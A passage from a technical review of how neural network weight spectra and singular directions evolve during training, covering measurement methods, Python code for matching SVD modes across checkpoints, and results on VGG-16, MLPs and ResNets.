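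The spike therefore couples the two directions even though the layers are aligned, but the coupling helps the second direction grow. The formulas of Watanabe and colleagues give a total of about 6 units of time for the two phases in this example, compared with about 11.5 without the spike. That comparison assumes infinitesimal steps. With finite steps, the high variance along the spike lowers the largest stable step size by roughly a factor of ten, which outweighs the time saved.

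The theory assumes one spike, two linear layers and small starting weights. Watanabe and colleagues leave open what happens with several spikes or with the gradually decaying variances of natural images.

### Strong directions that don't identify the class

*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) studies decaying variances in nonlinear networks. The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). In image patches whose statistics are the same everywhere, the amplitudes determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, while the phases carry the higher-order structure, including edges.

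In one experiment, two-layer networks were trained to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace. To test whether the networks used amplitudes or phases, the researchers swapped the phases between the two classes in the test set. At first the networks did as well on the swapped patches as on the originals, so they were relying on amplitudes. Later they did worse on the swapped patches, because they had begun to use phases.

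In another experiment, Ricci and colleagues made the amplitudes useless for classification in two ways, so that only the phases distinguished the classes. Setting every amplitude to one delayed the start of learning considerably. Learning was much faster when they gave both classes the natural amplitudes of one class, which kept some waves much stronger than others. They saw the same effect in a ResNet18, a convolutional network with shortcut connections, on a ten-class version of the ImageNet photographs and on CIFAR-100.

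Their model suggests why. SGD on a single neuron first picks up all the strong input directions, including those irrelevant to the task, and then forgets the irrelevant ones. The useful direction in the model is one of the strong ones, though not necessarily the strongest, and searching among a few strong directions is much easier than searching among all directions. The speed-up might not extend to class information in weak components.

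High variance can also lead a network to learn the wrong feature. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) uses a coloured version of MNIST with two labels, one for digits 0 to 4 and the other for 5 to 9. Ninety per cent of the images with the first label are red, and ninety per cent of those with the second are green. The top two principal components of the images mostly encode colour, which the networks learn early in training. Colour also predicts the label well, so the experiment can't separate the effects of variance and labels on this early preference.

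### Low image frequencies and simple functions

In photographs, the principal-components bias nearly coincides with a separate tendency to learn low image frequencies first, meaning broad, slowly varying patterns before fine detail. When the statistics are the same at every position, the principal components are waves. The amplitude of these waves in natural images falls roughly in inverse proportion to their frequency, so the top components are the broadest waves. In a dataset with most of its variance in fine detail, the principal-components bias should instead lead networks to learn fine detail before broad patterns.

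Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, made such a dataset by filtering the low frequencies out of CIFAR-10. The trained networks were most sensitive to whichever frequencies were common in their training images. This supports the idea that the data determine the preference, but the study examined finished networks to test a theory about penalties on large weights, so it gives little evidence about the order of learning.

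Evidence that networks learn low frequencies first is mixed. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) tested whether networks recognise broad categories early because they rely on low frequencies at that stage. It compared accuracy on blurred images at epochs 10 and 195 for a ResNet-50, and at epochs 5 and 140 for a ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Neither network relied more on low frequencies at the earlier epoch. Hacohen and Weinshall's projected-image curves peaked within a few epochs, so both results could be right if the preference for low frequencies had faded by the first checkpoint.

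"Frequency" also refers in this literature to how rapidly a network's output changes as its input changes. Spectral bias is the tendency to learn slowly changing functions first, and unlike the principal-components bias, it depends on the labels. Hacohen and Weinshall looked for it by measuring what share of an image's nearest neighbours have the same class, since a network needs a rapidly changing function to classify an image surrounded by other classes. Among the small mammals, this share had a correlation of 0.46 with how early networks learned the image when they measured distances between pixels, and 0.85 when they measured distances between features in the network's second-to-last layer. On a 20-class subset of ImageNet, the correlation using pixel distances was only 0.01. They suggest that spectral bias may matter more later in training, once the network has formed its features.

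## How to track singular directions while a small classifier trains

Hacohen and Weinshall tracked learning indirectly, by measuring accuracy on projected test images. A more direct method is to take the SVD of a layer's weights at many points in training and follow each singular direction from one point to the next. This takes little compute for a small CNN on CIFAR-10, but the results depend on several choices, starting with which matrix to decompose.

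### Turning a layer into a matrix

Suppose the network has four convolutional layers with 3 by 3 filters, followed by a linear output layer. A middle layer, say with 32 input and 64 output channels, is the best to start with, because the first and output layers have few singular values. The first layer's matrix has only 27 columns (three colours at nine positions), and the output layer's has only ten rows. *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues, 2026) also leaves out the first and last layers when tracking singular directions in networks that learn several tasks in turn.

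The middle layer's 18,432 weights form a 64 × 32 × 3 × 3 array. The usual unfolding is a 64 × 288 matrix that maps the patch of values under the filter to the 64 outputs at one position. A second unfolding is a 192 × 96 matrix whose rows combine the output channels with one of the filter's spatial axes and whose columns combine the input channels with the other.

Both unfoldings contain the same numbers, so their squared singular values have the same sum, but the individual values can differ. For example, a 3 by 3 filter with one input and one output channel might have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its usual unfolding is a single row of nine numbers, with one singular value of 1.73. The other is the 3 by 3 identity matrix, which has three singular values of 1.

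Neither matrix describes the convolution of a whole image. As Qing and Li (2026) explain in *Muon-C*, a convolution acts separately on each spatial frequency, with one small matrix per frequency that maps input channels to output channels. For the diagonal filter, these matrices are single numbers whose sizes range from 0 to 3. The filter triples a uniform image and removes some waves completely.

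This choice also affects training if the optimiser works on singular values, as Muon does. Qing and Li trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, giving every optimiser's updates the same average size. After 40,000 steps, the FID (a distance between generated and real images, where lower is better) was 22.26 with Muon on the usual unfolding and 9.87 with Muon applied separately to each frequency's matrix. The difference comes from which weights are in the same matrix. Qing and Li proved that rewriting the unfolded matrix in terms of frequencies would have no effect by itself, because rotating rows or columns does not change the singular values.

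Batch normalisation rescales each output channel separately, so multiplying one row of the unfolded matrix by ten does not change what the network computes in training, but it does change the matrix's singular values and directions. In a network with batch normalisation, the analysis is therefore worth repeating with all rows scaled to the same length.

### Saving checkpoints

With batches of 128 images, an epoch on CIFAR-10 takes 391 steps, and 50 epochs take 19,550. Saving the weights once per epoch would miss the period when the strongest directions grow. Saving them at steps 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 12, 15 and so on, with each step number about 25% larger than the last, is better and gives a little over 40 checkpoints for the whole run.

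Log-spaced checkpoints are sparse late in training, so any sudden change in step size needs a few extra checkpoints around it. Yunis and colleagues saw the spectra of VGG-16 change sharply midway through a 164-epoch run, probably because they had cut the step size tenfold at epoch 82. It also helps to save the update made at each checkpoint, and to compute the SVDs in 32-bit precision even if the network trains in 16-bit, as Kallel and colleagues did.

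### Matching modes between checkpoints

SVD routines return singular values in descending order, so the "second direction" at one checkpoint may be the "first direction" at the next. Consider this matrix as s rises from 0.5 to 1.5:

```
W = | 1     0.05 |
    | 0.05  s    |
```

The top singular value is 1.005 at the start, 1.05 at s = 1 and 1.505 at the end. The original top direction, which mostly connects the first input to the first output, keeps a strength of about 1 throughout, and a different direction overtakes it. On a plot of the top singular value, this looks like one strong direction that stays flat for a while and then starts to grow.

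The two singular values come within 0.1 of each other and then separate without meeting. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) derives this behaviour for the eigenvalues of a matrix that changes during training. The eigenvalues repel each other more strongly the closer they get, and their eigenvectors swap roles as the eigenvalues approach and separate.

Kallel and colleagues follow modes by their vectors instead. The overlap between mode k at one checkpoint and mode l at the next is

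M = (uₖ·uₗ′)(vₖ·vₗ′)

where the primes mark the later checkpoint. An SVD may flip the signs of u and v together, which leaves M unchanged. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing of all modes with the largest total overlap. In the example, the first top direction has an overlap of 0.04 with the final top direction and 0.96 with the final second direction, so the pairing is clear. For comparison, two unrelated modes of a 64 by 288 matrix typically have an overlap of around 0.007 in size.

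```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.optimize import linear_sum_assignment

def unfold(kernel):                   # out x in x k x k -> out x (in*k*k)
    return kernel.reshape(kernel.shape[0], -1)

def match(W_old, W_new):
    U, s, Vt = np.linalg.svd(W_old, full_matrices=False)
    X, r, Yt = np.linalg.svd(W_new, full_matrices=False)
    overlap = (U.T @ X) * (Vt @ Yt.T)
    old, new = linear_sum_assignment(overlap, maximize=True)
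    return new, overlap[old, new]     # new[k] is the partner of old mode k

def learned_fraction(W, W_final, k):
    U, s, Vt = np.linalg.svd(W_final, full_matrices=False)
    return U[:, k] @ W @ Vt[k] / s[k]
```

Because the pairing doesn't use singular values, comparing the values of matched modes checks it independently. In Kallel and colleagues' ResNet-18, matched modes had similar singular values before and after a task, measured relative to the edge of the random spectrum.

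Matching can still fail when a checkpoint falls in the middle of a crossing. At s = 1, both singular directions are equal mixtures of the original two. The top direction from the start has an overlap of 0.60 with the current top direction and 0.40 with the second. Matching from the start to s = 1 and then to the end therefore pairs top with top, the same mistake as sorting. Saving more checkpoints does not help, because the vectors then turn gradually from one role to the other. Comparing checkpoints on either side of the crossing avoids the problem, as does following the two modes as a single plane.

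For a group of K modes, Kallel and colleagues measure how much of the group's space survives:

persistence = (1/2K) Σₖ Σₗ [(uₖ·uₗ′)² + (vₖ·vₗ′)²]

Here k runs over the group at the earlier checkpoint and l over the corresponding group at the later one. Persistence is 1 if the later group's space contains all of the earlier group's space. By chance, it would on average equal the later group's share of all the modes, which is 2/64 ≈ 0.03 for a pair in the example layer.

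### Rates of change

The rate at which a singular value changes is

dσₖ/dt = uₖᵀ(dW/dt)vₖ

The formula for the change in σₖ comes from differentiating both sides of Wvₖ = σₖuₖ and multiplying by uₖᵀ. The terms containing the changes in uₖ and vₖ vanish because a vector of fixed length can change only at right angles to itself. Under plain SGD, one step therefore changes σₖ by about −η uₖᵀGvₖ, where η is the step size and G the gradient. With momentum or Muon, the saved update replaces −ηG. Comparing the predicted and measured changes over a single step is a good test of the code.

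In the 2 by 2 example, only the entry s changes. The formula gives the top singular value a rate of 0.01 at s = 0.5, 0.5 at s = 1 and 0.99 at s = 1.5. All three rates are correct, but the top singular direction changes as s increases, so they are not rates for one fixed direction.

The singular vectors turn as well. Write J = Uᵀ(dW/dt)V, where the columns of U and V are the singular vectors. The diagonal entries of J are the rates of the singular values. Off the diagonal, uₖ turns towards uₗ at the rate

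(σₖJₗₖ + σₗJₖₗ) / (σₖ² − σₗ²)

When singular values are close together, the denominator is small and their vectors can turn quickly even if the weights hardly change. The weaker singular values usually lie closer together, so their vectors are less stable whether or not the network is learning anything along them.

Yunis and colleagues found that the top singular vectors settle earlier than the rest. They compared each checkpoint's singular vectors with the final ones at the same position in the sorted list, so a swap between two weak modes would lower their score just as a real change of direction would. The top vectors probably do settle early, but matching modes across checkpoints would give a better estimate of how late the others settle.

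Goyal and Ramkumar (2026), in *Spectrally Targeted Muon*, measure how much of an update turns the singular vectors without changing the singular values. This share is one minus the ratio of the summed squared diagonal entries of J to the summed squared entries of the update. In practice it is very close to 1, but even a random update to a 64 by 288 matrix would give about 0.997, because only 64 of its 18,432 entries are on the diagonal. Goyal and Ramkumar therefore plot the negative logarithm of one minus the share.

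SGD noise adds terms that the rate formula leaves out. *From SGD to Spectra* (2025) derives them on the assumption that the noise is equally strong in every weight. These terms push neighbouring singular values apart, more strongly the closer the values are. Noise alone can therefore widen the gaps between singular values, so a growing gap isn't by itself a sign of learning.

### Learned fractions and threshold times

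A classifier has no known target strength for each mode, so the final weights have to serve as the reference. For a run that ends at step T, the learned fraction of mode k is

fₖ(t) = uₖ(T)ᵀ W(t) vₖ(T) / σₖ(T)

The directions stay fixed at their final values, so this measure needs no matching. Dividing a matched singular value by its final value can overstate early learning, because random starting weights have singular values well above zero. The largest is around 2 for the example layer at a common starting scale, so a mode that ended at 4 could appear half learned before the first step. The fixed-direction measure usually starts near zero for such a mode.

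The measure starts near 1 for modes that hardly change in training, because their final directions are mostly those of the random starting weights. It is therefore useful only for modes that clearly stand out from the random part of the spectrum at the end of training.

The threshold time is the first step at which fₖ passes a chosen value, interpolated between checkpoints on the logarithmic scale. Comparing the times for 10, 50 and 90 per cent shows whether the order of the modes depends on the threshold. The slowest mode's time divided by the fastest mode's time is a simple measure of how unevenly the modes learn.

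This definition can mislead in two ways. Under cross-entropy the weights may keep growing, so a longer run would raise the final strengths and lower every earlier learned fraction. Directions that grew and then disappeared also don't show up, but repeating the calculation with a checkpoint from the middle of training as the reference will reveal them.

### Summarising a spectrum in one number

Effective rank is based on the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ is each singular value divided by the sum of all of them. Goyal and Ramkumar define effective rank as exp(H), while Yunis and colleagues call H itself the effective rank and divide it by the number of singular values, R. Stable rank is Σσᵢ²/σ₁².

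For the singular values 8, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 2.303 = 0.639, so the effective rank is 1.89. The stable rank is (64 + 1 + 1)/64 = 1.03. Adding more weak directions separates the measures further:

| Measure | Formula | 8, 1, 1 | One 8 and 63 ones | 64 ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | exp(H) | 1.89 | 56.2 | 64 |
| Normalised effective rank | exp(H)/R | 0.63 | 0.88 | 1 |
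| Normalised entropy | H/R | 0.21 | 0.063 | 0.065 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ²/σ₁² | 1.03 | 1.98 | 64 |

The matrix in the fourth column has one direction eight times as strong as any other. Its stable rank is about 2, but its effective rank is 56 out of a possible 64. Stable rank squares the singular values, so it depends mainly on the top direction, whereas effective rank depends heavily on the many weak ones. A paper that reports only one of them can make the same network look either dominated by one direction or nearly flat.

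The normalised entropy also depends on layer width. A flat spectrum of R singular values scores ln R/R, which is 0.065 for R = 64 but 0.012 for R = 512. Wide layers therefore score lower than narrow ones regardless of their structure, and Yunis and colleagues suspect that differences in channel number caused the blocks visible in their VGG plots. The score works for comparing one layer over time, but exp(H)/R is better for comparing different layers.

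### Alignment between neighbouring layers

In the solvable linear models, each output direction of one layer is an input direction of the next. This follows from a condition on the starting weights, known as balancedness, under which Wᵢ₊₁ᵀWᵢ₊₁ = WᵢWᵢᵀ. Yunis sees no reason to expect ordinary networks to satisfy it, so it has to be measured. With uⱼ from one layer and vₖ′ from the next, the alignment is

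Aⱼₖ = |uⱼ·vₖ′|

Yunis and colleagues average the diagonal entries A₁₁ to A₁₀,₁₀ into a single score. Two perfectly aligned layers score 1, and random directions over 64 channels score about 0.10.

In a convolutional network, each input direction of the next layer covers nine pixel positions, while the output direction of the previous layer covers one. Yunis and colleagues use only the centre position, because the edges of the filters were less aligned on average. If an input direction is spread evenly over the nine positions, its centre part has length one third, so the alignment can't exceed 0.33 unless you rescale that part to length one. The score also pairs modes by rank, so it can miss an aligned pair whose ranks differ between the two layers.

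### Following the features

The top direction of a feature matrix needs a different comparison, since the units of a hidden layer have no fixed meaning across networks. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Common Principal Subspace of Deep Features in Neural Networks*, use the singular vector on the image side instead. With one row per image, this vector p has one entry for every image, and the angle between a checkpoint's vector and the final one is

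angle(t) = arccos |p(t)·p(T)|

Every checkpoint must be run on the same images in the same order. Liu, Xiong and colleagues computed the top singular vector of the features entering the final layer. For supervised CNN classifiers on CIFAR-10, the angle between the top vectors they compared typically fell from 70–80 degrees early in training to about 10 degrees. Because the method needs only the top vector, they could use an approximate randomised SVD, which took 0.41 seconds on a matrix of 50,000 images by 256 features, compared with 44.88 seconds for a full SVD.

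They applied the SVD to the features without first subtracting the average, and ReLU features are never negative. The top vector may therefore mostly reflect how strongly each image activates the layer overall, with entries of the same sign. Two such vectors are close even if they have nothing else in common. If the entries of each have a mean of 1 and independent variations of size 0.3, the angle between them is only 23 degrees. In ResNet-50, the top direction accounted for more than half of the sum of squares and the second for less than a tenth, which is what a large average would produce. Liu, Xiong and colleagues checked that the entries of p were not all identical, but this doesn't rule out the effect of a shared average, which requires only that the entries have the same sign.

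The centred version subtracts each feature's average over the images, so the angle measures agreement about how images differ. Even with centring, the angle can mislead late in training, when the class averages may be about equally far apart. The nine leading singular values would then be nearly equal and the top vector could rotate freely, so the persistence of all nine directions as a group is a better measure. Reporting the angle with and without centring shows how much of the top direction is just the average.

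### The random-matrix edge

Even an untrained layer has a largest singular value, so you need a baseline to tell which directions training has created. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the range of singular values for a large matrix of independent random entries with mean zero. If γ is the shorter side divided by the longer one, and s is the variance of the entries times the longer side, the range runs from √s(1 − √γ) to √s(1 + √γ).

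For the 64 by 288 matrix with an entry variance of 2/288, a common starting value for ReLU layers, the singular values range from 0.75 to 2.08. In the 192 by 96 unfolding, the same weights have singular values from 0.34 to 1.97. The edge therefore has to be calculated for the unfolding used in the analysis.

Training changes s, so Kallel and colleagues re-estimate it for each matrix at each checkpoint. They divide the median squared singular value by the median the law predicts for s = 1. A few very large values barely change the median, so the strong directions don't distort the fit much. Before training, fewer than 0.2 per cent of the modes lay outside the fitted range.

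*Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) compares two other ways of fitting the edge. In one fully connected layer with 350 singular values, both methods put 10 above the edge on MNIST and 61 on CIFAR-10, where the law fitted less well. In an MLP trained on MNIST at the same step size, batches of 64 left more singular values outside the range than batches of 256, and the largest values were much larger. Comparing the spectra of two runs therefore requires the same batch size and step size, or a separate test of their effect.

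The law fits some tasks better than others. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) found a steady random range with a few outliers in CIFAR-10 networks, but training a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, reshaped the whole spectrum.

A network may have learned something along a direction even if the singular value is still below the edge. Adding a rank-one signal to a random matrix produces an outlier only once the signal is strong enough, about 0.97 in the 64 by 288 example. A weak mode can therefore grow with no visible effect on the spectrum, then seem to appear suddenly. Counting outliers overstates how late weak modes are learned, while the learned fraction along fixed directions has no such threshold.

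### Seeds and step sizes

Threshold times, spectra and the image-side feature vectors can be compared between runs with different starting weights, but singular vectors of hidden layers can't be matched because the hidden units have no common order. Yunis and colleagues averaged three seeds, Kallel and colleagues averaged five, and Goyal and Ramkumar ran each variant 20 times. The most sensitive way to test an intervention is to start the runs with and without it from the same checkpoint and use the same order of images.

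Comparisons between optimisers depend heavily on the step size. Goyal and Ramkumar used one step size for all the optimisers in their CIFAR-10 experiment, with a network and training recipe designed around Muon, so some of the gap between Muon and SGD could come from using the wrong step size for SGD. Qing and Li matched update sizes and also tuned each optimiser separately with an equal budget. After tuning, the FID scores at the end of training were 3.42 for their method and 3.54 for Muon on the usual unfolding, a much smaller gap than at step 40,000 with matched updates.

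Tuning shows which optimiser is better in practice, but matching the size of the updates isolates the effect of their shape. Suppose a gradient has singular values 8, 1 and 1, and Muon sets all three to 1. Scaling the gradient to the same overall size as Muon's update gives 1.71, 0.21 and 0.21, so the weak directions still move 4.7 times as far under Muon. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026), a paper that an AI system wrote almost entirely, includes this control in small matrix problems, where gradient descent with matched updates did not reproduce Muon's behaviour.

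### Interventions

None of these measurements is enough by itself to show that a strong direction slows a weak one. Showing that requires intervening on the strong direction and measuring how the weak one's threshold time changes.

One way is to hold the strong direction fixed by projecting the updates. Let P_U and P_V be the projections onto the chosen output and input directions. Kallel and colleagues replace each update ΔW with

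(I − P_U) ΔW (I − P_V)

The chosen modes then keep their singular values and vectors exactly. For a single mode of the 64 by 288 matrix, this blocks 351 of the 18,432 independent ways the matrix can change, or 1.9 per cent. One of the 351 changes the mode's strength, and the other 350 connect the mode to the rest of the matrix. Subtracting only (uᵀΔWv)uvᵀ blocks changes in strength but lets the vectors turn, so comparing the two versions separates the effect of fixing the strength from the effect of fixing the vectors.

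The projection has to act on both the gradient and the optimiser's final update, because momentum, weight decay and Adam's rescaling can bring the blocked part back. As a control, Kallel and colleagues blocked an equal number of randomly chosen modes from the random part of the spectrum. This shows how much of the effect arises because blocking any directions leaves the network less room to learn.

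Another option is to rescale the update's singular values. Goyal and Ramkumar set either the values above a threshold or those below it to 1, and leave the rest unchanged. With a threshold of 5, singular values of 8, 1 and 1 become 1, 1 and 1 in the first version and stay the same in the second. The first version changes values abruptly at the threshold, so 5.1 becomes 1 while 4.9 is unchanged.

Muon normally approximates the rescaling with a few matrix multiplications, and the approximation error can affect results. When Goyal and Ramkumar switched to a more accurate polynomial and raised the number of iterations from three to seven, the accuracy of one variant rose from 91.2 to 93.4 per cent, while ordinary Muon's did not change. In a small CNN, an exact SVD of each update avoids this error.

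A third option is to change the optimiser for the convolutional layers only and keep the original one for the output layer, biases and normalisation parameters. Any change in how fast the convolutional modes learn then comes from how the optimiser treats those layers. Using Muon on different unfoldings of the same kernels, as Qing and Li did, narrows the cause further to the choice of matrix each kernel is unfolded into.

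Each intervention should be run at the original step size and again at a retuned one. If weak directions are learned faster at the original step size, the strong direction was affecting them through the gradients. If they are learned faster only after retuning, the strong direction was probably limiting the step size that all directions share.

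## How the weight spectra of small classifiers change during training

Yunis and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 for 164 epochs and tracked the singular values of its weight matrices. In the 12th convolutional layer, which has 512 singular values, the largest grew far more than the rest. The effective rank fell in nearly every layer.

The training settings came from earlier work on the same network, so the result reflects ordinary training. The optimizer was SGD with batches of 128 images and a momentum of 0.9. The step size started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold at epochs 82, 120 and 160. Weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step, had a coefficient of 0.0001.

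Removing half of the directions from every matrix except the output layer's, without retraining, tests whether the large singular values matter. When only the half with the larger singular values was kept, the training and validation losses stayed close to those of the full network. Keeping only the other half worked less well.

Half of the directions in the 12th layer is still 256, while a linear network with ten outputs needs at most ten modes. The test shows that VGG-16 can do without its weaker directions, but it doesn't measure how much the top direction or the top ten directions contribute.

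### Alignment between layers

The linear theory relies on neighbouring layers sharing singular directions, but in VGG-16 their top directions were not aligned at the start. A weak alignment appeared soon after training began and then faded. In his 2026 thesis, Yunis concludes that the rank falls by a different mechanism than the theory's.

This conclusion may be too strong, because the alignment score compares only the weight matrices and leaves out the nonlinear step between them. Yunis says it is unclear how the measure applies to nonlinear networks, and he suspects that alignment would be visible in the layers' outputs for particular images.

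A simpler network, a four-layer MLP trained on CIFAR-10, also came closer to the theory. Its middle layers became strongly aligned and stayed aligned, even though the network was nonlinear and Yunis and colleagues used no weight decay. The MLP and VGG-16 differ in depth, layer type and step size, so it isn't clear which of these weakened the alignment in VGG-16.

### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks all singular values by the same fraction at each step. In the usual implementation, that fraction is the step size times the coefficient, and a momentum of 0.9 multiplies it by about ten. For the VGG-16 run, the fraction is 0.01 per cent per step. If neither the gradient nor its noise acted on a direction, its strength would fall to 4 per cent of its starting value by epoch 82. It would then shrink by only about another 15 per cent over the rest of the run, when the step size is smaller. The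 gradient keeps restoring directions that reduce the loss, so weight decay widens the gap between strong and weak directions.

Yunis and colleagues trained VGG-16 with weight decay coefficients from 0 to 0.1. More weight decay lowered the effective rank further, until all the singular values collapsed towards zero. Moderate amounts sometimes gave better performance than none. Networks trained with more weight decay also lost less performance when the weaker half of their singular directions was removed.

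In an MNIST experiment, Yunis trained a 12-layer MLP with 400 units per layer on only 2,000 images, starting from weights eight times their normal scale. The network fitted its training images long before it could classify new ones, a delay known as grokking. The effective rank of the weights fell when the error on new images dropped. Neither change happened without enough weight decay.

The low rank may not have caused the improvement. Random weights that large could obscure the learned directions until weight decay shrinks them, which would lower both the rank and the error.

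### True and random labels

Yunis and colleagues trained the four-layer MLP on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and again with completely random ones. Both versions used SGD for 300 epochs with momentum 0.9 and a constant step size of 0.001, and both reached zero training error. The middle layers had a much higher effective rank with random labels. Alignment between these layers lasted with the correct labels, but with random labels it appeared early and then disappeared.

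The likely reason is that images in a real class have something in common, so a few directions are enough to classify thousands of them. A class with random labels is just a random sample of the images, and the average of 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images differs from the average of the whole training set by only about 1 per cent of a pixel's standard deviation. The network then has to tell the images apart one by one, which takes many directions. This fits with Hacohen and Weinshall's finding that shuffled labels force a network to use the weak components of the images.

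Yunis found the same contrast, though less clearly, in VGG-16 networks trained with a constant step size of 0.01 and no weight decay. The images, architecture and optimiser were the same for both kinds of label, so a low effective rank depends on structure in the labels. A network can also fit its training set perfectly without concentrating its weights in a few directions, as the MLP with random labels did.

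### Outliers from the random bulk

Lauditi and colleagues tracked the singular values of a convolutional layer in the first residual block of ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. The bulk, which is the range expected of a random matrix, stayed where it was, while a few singular values left it over thousands of steps and kept growing.

In VGG-16, by contrast, the effective rank fell in almost all layers. Weight decay may explain part of the difference, because it shrinks the many weak directions and Lauditi and colleagues' theory does not include it.

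The usual formula for when an outlier appears assumes that the weight changes made by training are independent of the random starting weights. In a neural network they aren't, because each gradient is computed from signals that have passed through those starting weights. Lauditi and colleagues derived a condition that accounts for this dependence. The condition accurately predicted how the outliers grew in a tanh network with three hidden layers, trained on an artificial task with ten inputs.

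The outliers behaved almost the same in ResNets of width 256 and 2,048. All these networks used μP, which scales the starting weights and step sizes so that hidden features change by a similar amount at every width. For a square layer with N units on each side and random entries of variance one, the bulk ends at about 2√N. Under μP, the strength of the part that training adds is also proportional to √N, so whether it leaves the bulk does not depend on width.

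In deep linear networks, Lauditi and colleagues compared μP with the NTK parameterisation, an older scaling in which very wide networks hardly change their features. The timing and growth of the outliers depended much more on width under the NTK parameterisation than under μP, so a plot of outliers against width needs to be labelled with the parameterisation used.

The output scale also affects the outliers in the spectrum. Lauditi and colleagues divide the network's output by a constant γ and multiply the step size by γ². The weights then have to move further to produce the same change in output, and each update to a hidden layer is proportional to γ. In their linear networks, a larger γ gave larger outliers after the same number of steps. At very small γ, the hidden features barely change and the network behaves like a model that is linear in its parameters.

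Training is expected to produce a few outliers and leave the bulk steady only when the number of outputs is small compared with the width, as with the ten classes of CIFAR-10. In a linear model with about as many outputs as hidden units, a single training step changed the whole bulk. This could explain why training on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, reshaped the full spectrum, but the analysis covers only the first step.

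### Small and large step sizes

Changing the step size can also decide whether an outlier appears. In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2023), Wang, Engel and colleagues trained the same two-layer network in several ways on artificial data. The network had 1,000 inputs and 1,500 hidden units, and they used 2,000 training examples whose target depended mainly on one direction of the input. They compared the trained networks with a linearised version, which approximates the network by its slope at the starting weights and so can't learn new features.

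| Training | Step size | Test error | Weight spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on all examples | 5.0 | 0.364 | Unchanged |
| SGD | 0.1 | 0.369 | Unchanged |
| SGD | 22.0 | 0.238 | Bulk with an outlier |
| Adam | 0.092 | 0.211 | Heavy tail |
| Linearised network | – | 0.319 | – |

In a sweep of SGD step sizes, an outlier appeared in the weight spectrum only above a threshold. As the step size passed this threshold, the top singular direction of the weights also lined up with the direction that determined the target. These step sizes are not comparable with those for VGG-16, because the network uses the NTK parameterisation.

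Wang and colleagues proved that gradient descent with a suitably small step size leaves the bulk of the spectrum unchanged if only the first layer is trained and the network is wide enough. The proof bounds the total change in the weights but does not rule out outliers.

In the experiment, the starting weights have a total size (the square root of the sum of their squares) of about 1,225, and their largest singular value is about 70. A change of size 100, only 8 per cent of the total, would create a clear outlier if it were along a single direction, but would be invisible in the spectrum if it were spread over all 1,000 directions.

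They also trained a small CNN on a two-class version of CIFAR, but measured its neural tangent kernel, a matrix that compares the network's gradients for each pair of images. The kernel's spectrum stayed the same under full-batch gradient descent, grew a heavier tail under SGD, and grew the heaviest tail under Adam. Test accuracy was 79 per cent with full-batch gradient descent, 84 per cent with SGD and 86.4 per cent with Adam. These results agree with those on artificial data but don't show how the CNN's weight spectra changed.

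### How much of the growth is noise

Some of the spreading may come from SGD noise, which pushes neighbouring singular values apart. *From SGD to Spectra* models the push that σⱼ gives σₖ as proportional to σₖ/(σₖ² − σⱼ²). For σₖ = 2, this ratio is 5.1 when σⱼ = 1.9 and 0.67 when σⱼ = 1.

The paper compares the model's predictions with the measured top eight singular values of an MLP layer during 800 training batches on CIFAR-10. The predictions, which used gradient information from training, were close until about batch 300, then became less accurate as the largest values pulled away from the rest. The paper suggests this happened because real SGD noise is stronger in some directions than in others, which the model leaves out.

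A second formula in the paper describes the spectrum after long training. It predicts a density that falls off as exp(−cσ²), where c is a constant, so very large singular values should be rare. The fitted curve underpredicted the number of large values by a wide margin. Noise of this kind can explain some early spreading, but the large outliers require a sustained push from the gradient.

### Large singular values and useful features

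A network can learn a lot while its weight spectrum stays the same. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the two networks whose spectra did not change explained 64 and 61 per cent of the variance in the test targets. Hacohen and Weinshall's wide linear networks learned some directions much faster than others while their weights stayed close to their initial values. Singular values that stay constant during training are therefore no evidence that a network learns all directions at the same speed.

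Large singular values can also be useless. Wang and colleagues describe a network that developed a heavy-tailed weight spectrum during training but predicted the test targets worse than a constant guess would. In another task, the target depended on five input directions. The 100 strongest weight directions lined up with these five much better under Adam than under SGD or gradient descent, and the Adam network generalised best. The strong directions need to match the task, and we can't tell whether they do from the singular values alone.

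There is better evidence that the top directions of VGG-16 are useful. Yunis and colleagues kept only the largest 5 per cent of weights at the end of training, reset them to their values at epoch 4, and retrained the network. The top singular directions of the earlier layers developed roughly as in the full network, while the bottom ones did not match at all. When they instead kept a random 5 per cent, with the same share in each layer, the top directions did not develop this way and the network stopped improving.

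A useful direction can also crowd out others that would solve the task. Yunis used a dataset by Shah and colleagues in which each image joins an MNIST digit to a CIFAR photograph. A zero always comes with a car and a one with a truck, so either half is enough to predict the label. Shah and colleagues had found that networks relied entirely on the digit, and that changing the photograph did not change their predictions.

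Yunis trained networks on this dataset in several rounds. After each round, he blocked the next network from using the top input directions of every weight matrix in the network just trained. The middle layers of networks from later rounds contained much more information about the photographs than those from early rounds.

Only the blocked directions in the first layer have a clear meaning, because they are patterns of pixels, while hidden units have no common order across networks. Even so, the experiment shows that a normally trained network can largely fail to learn a feature that predicts the label perfectly.

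## Where the dominant top direction comes from and how it limits the step size

Some of the imbalance between directions exists before training. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so each unit's average output is above zero, and the feature vectors of all images point partly in the same direction. This shared direction is usually the top direction of the layer's feature matrix, and its eigenvalue can be hundreds of times larger than the others.

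### The average activation

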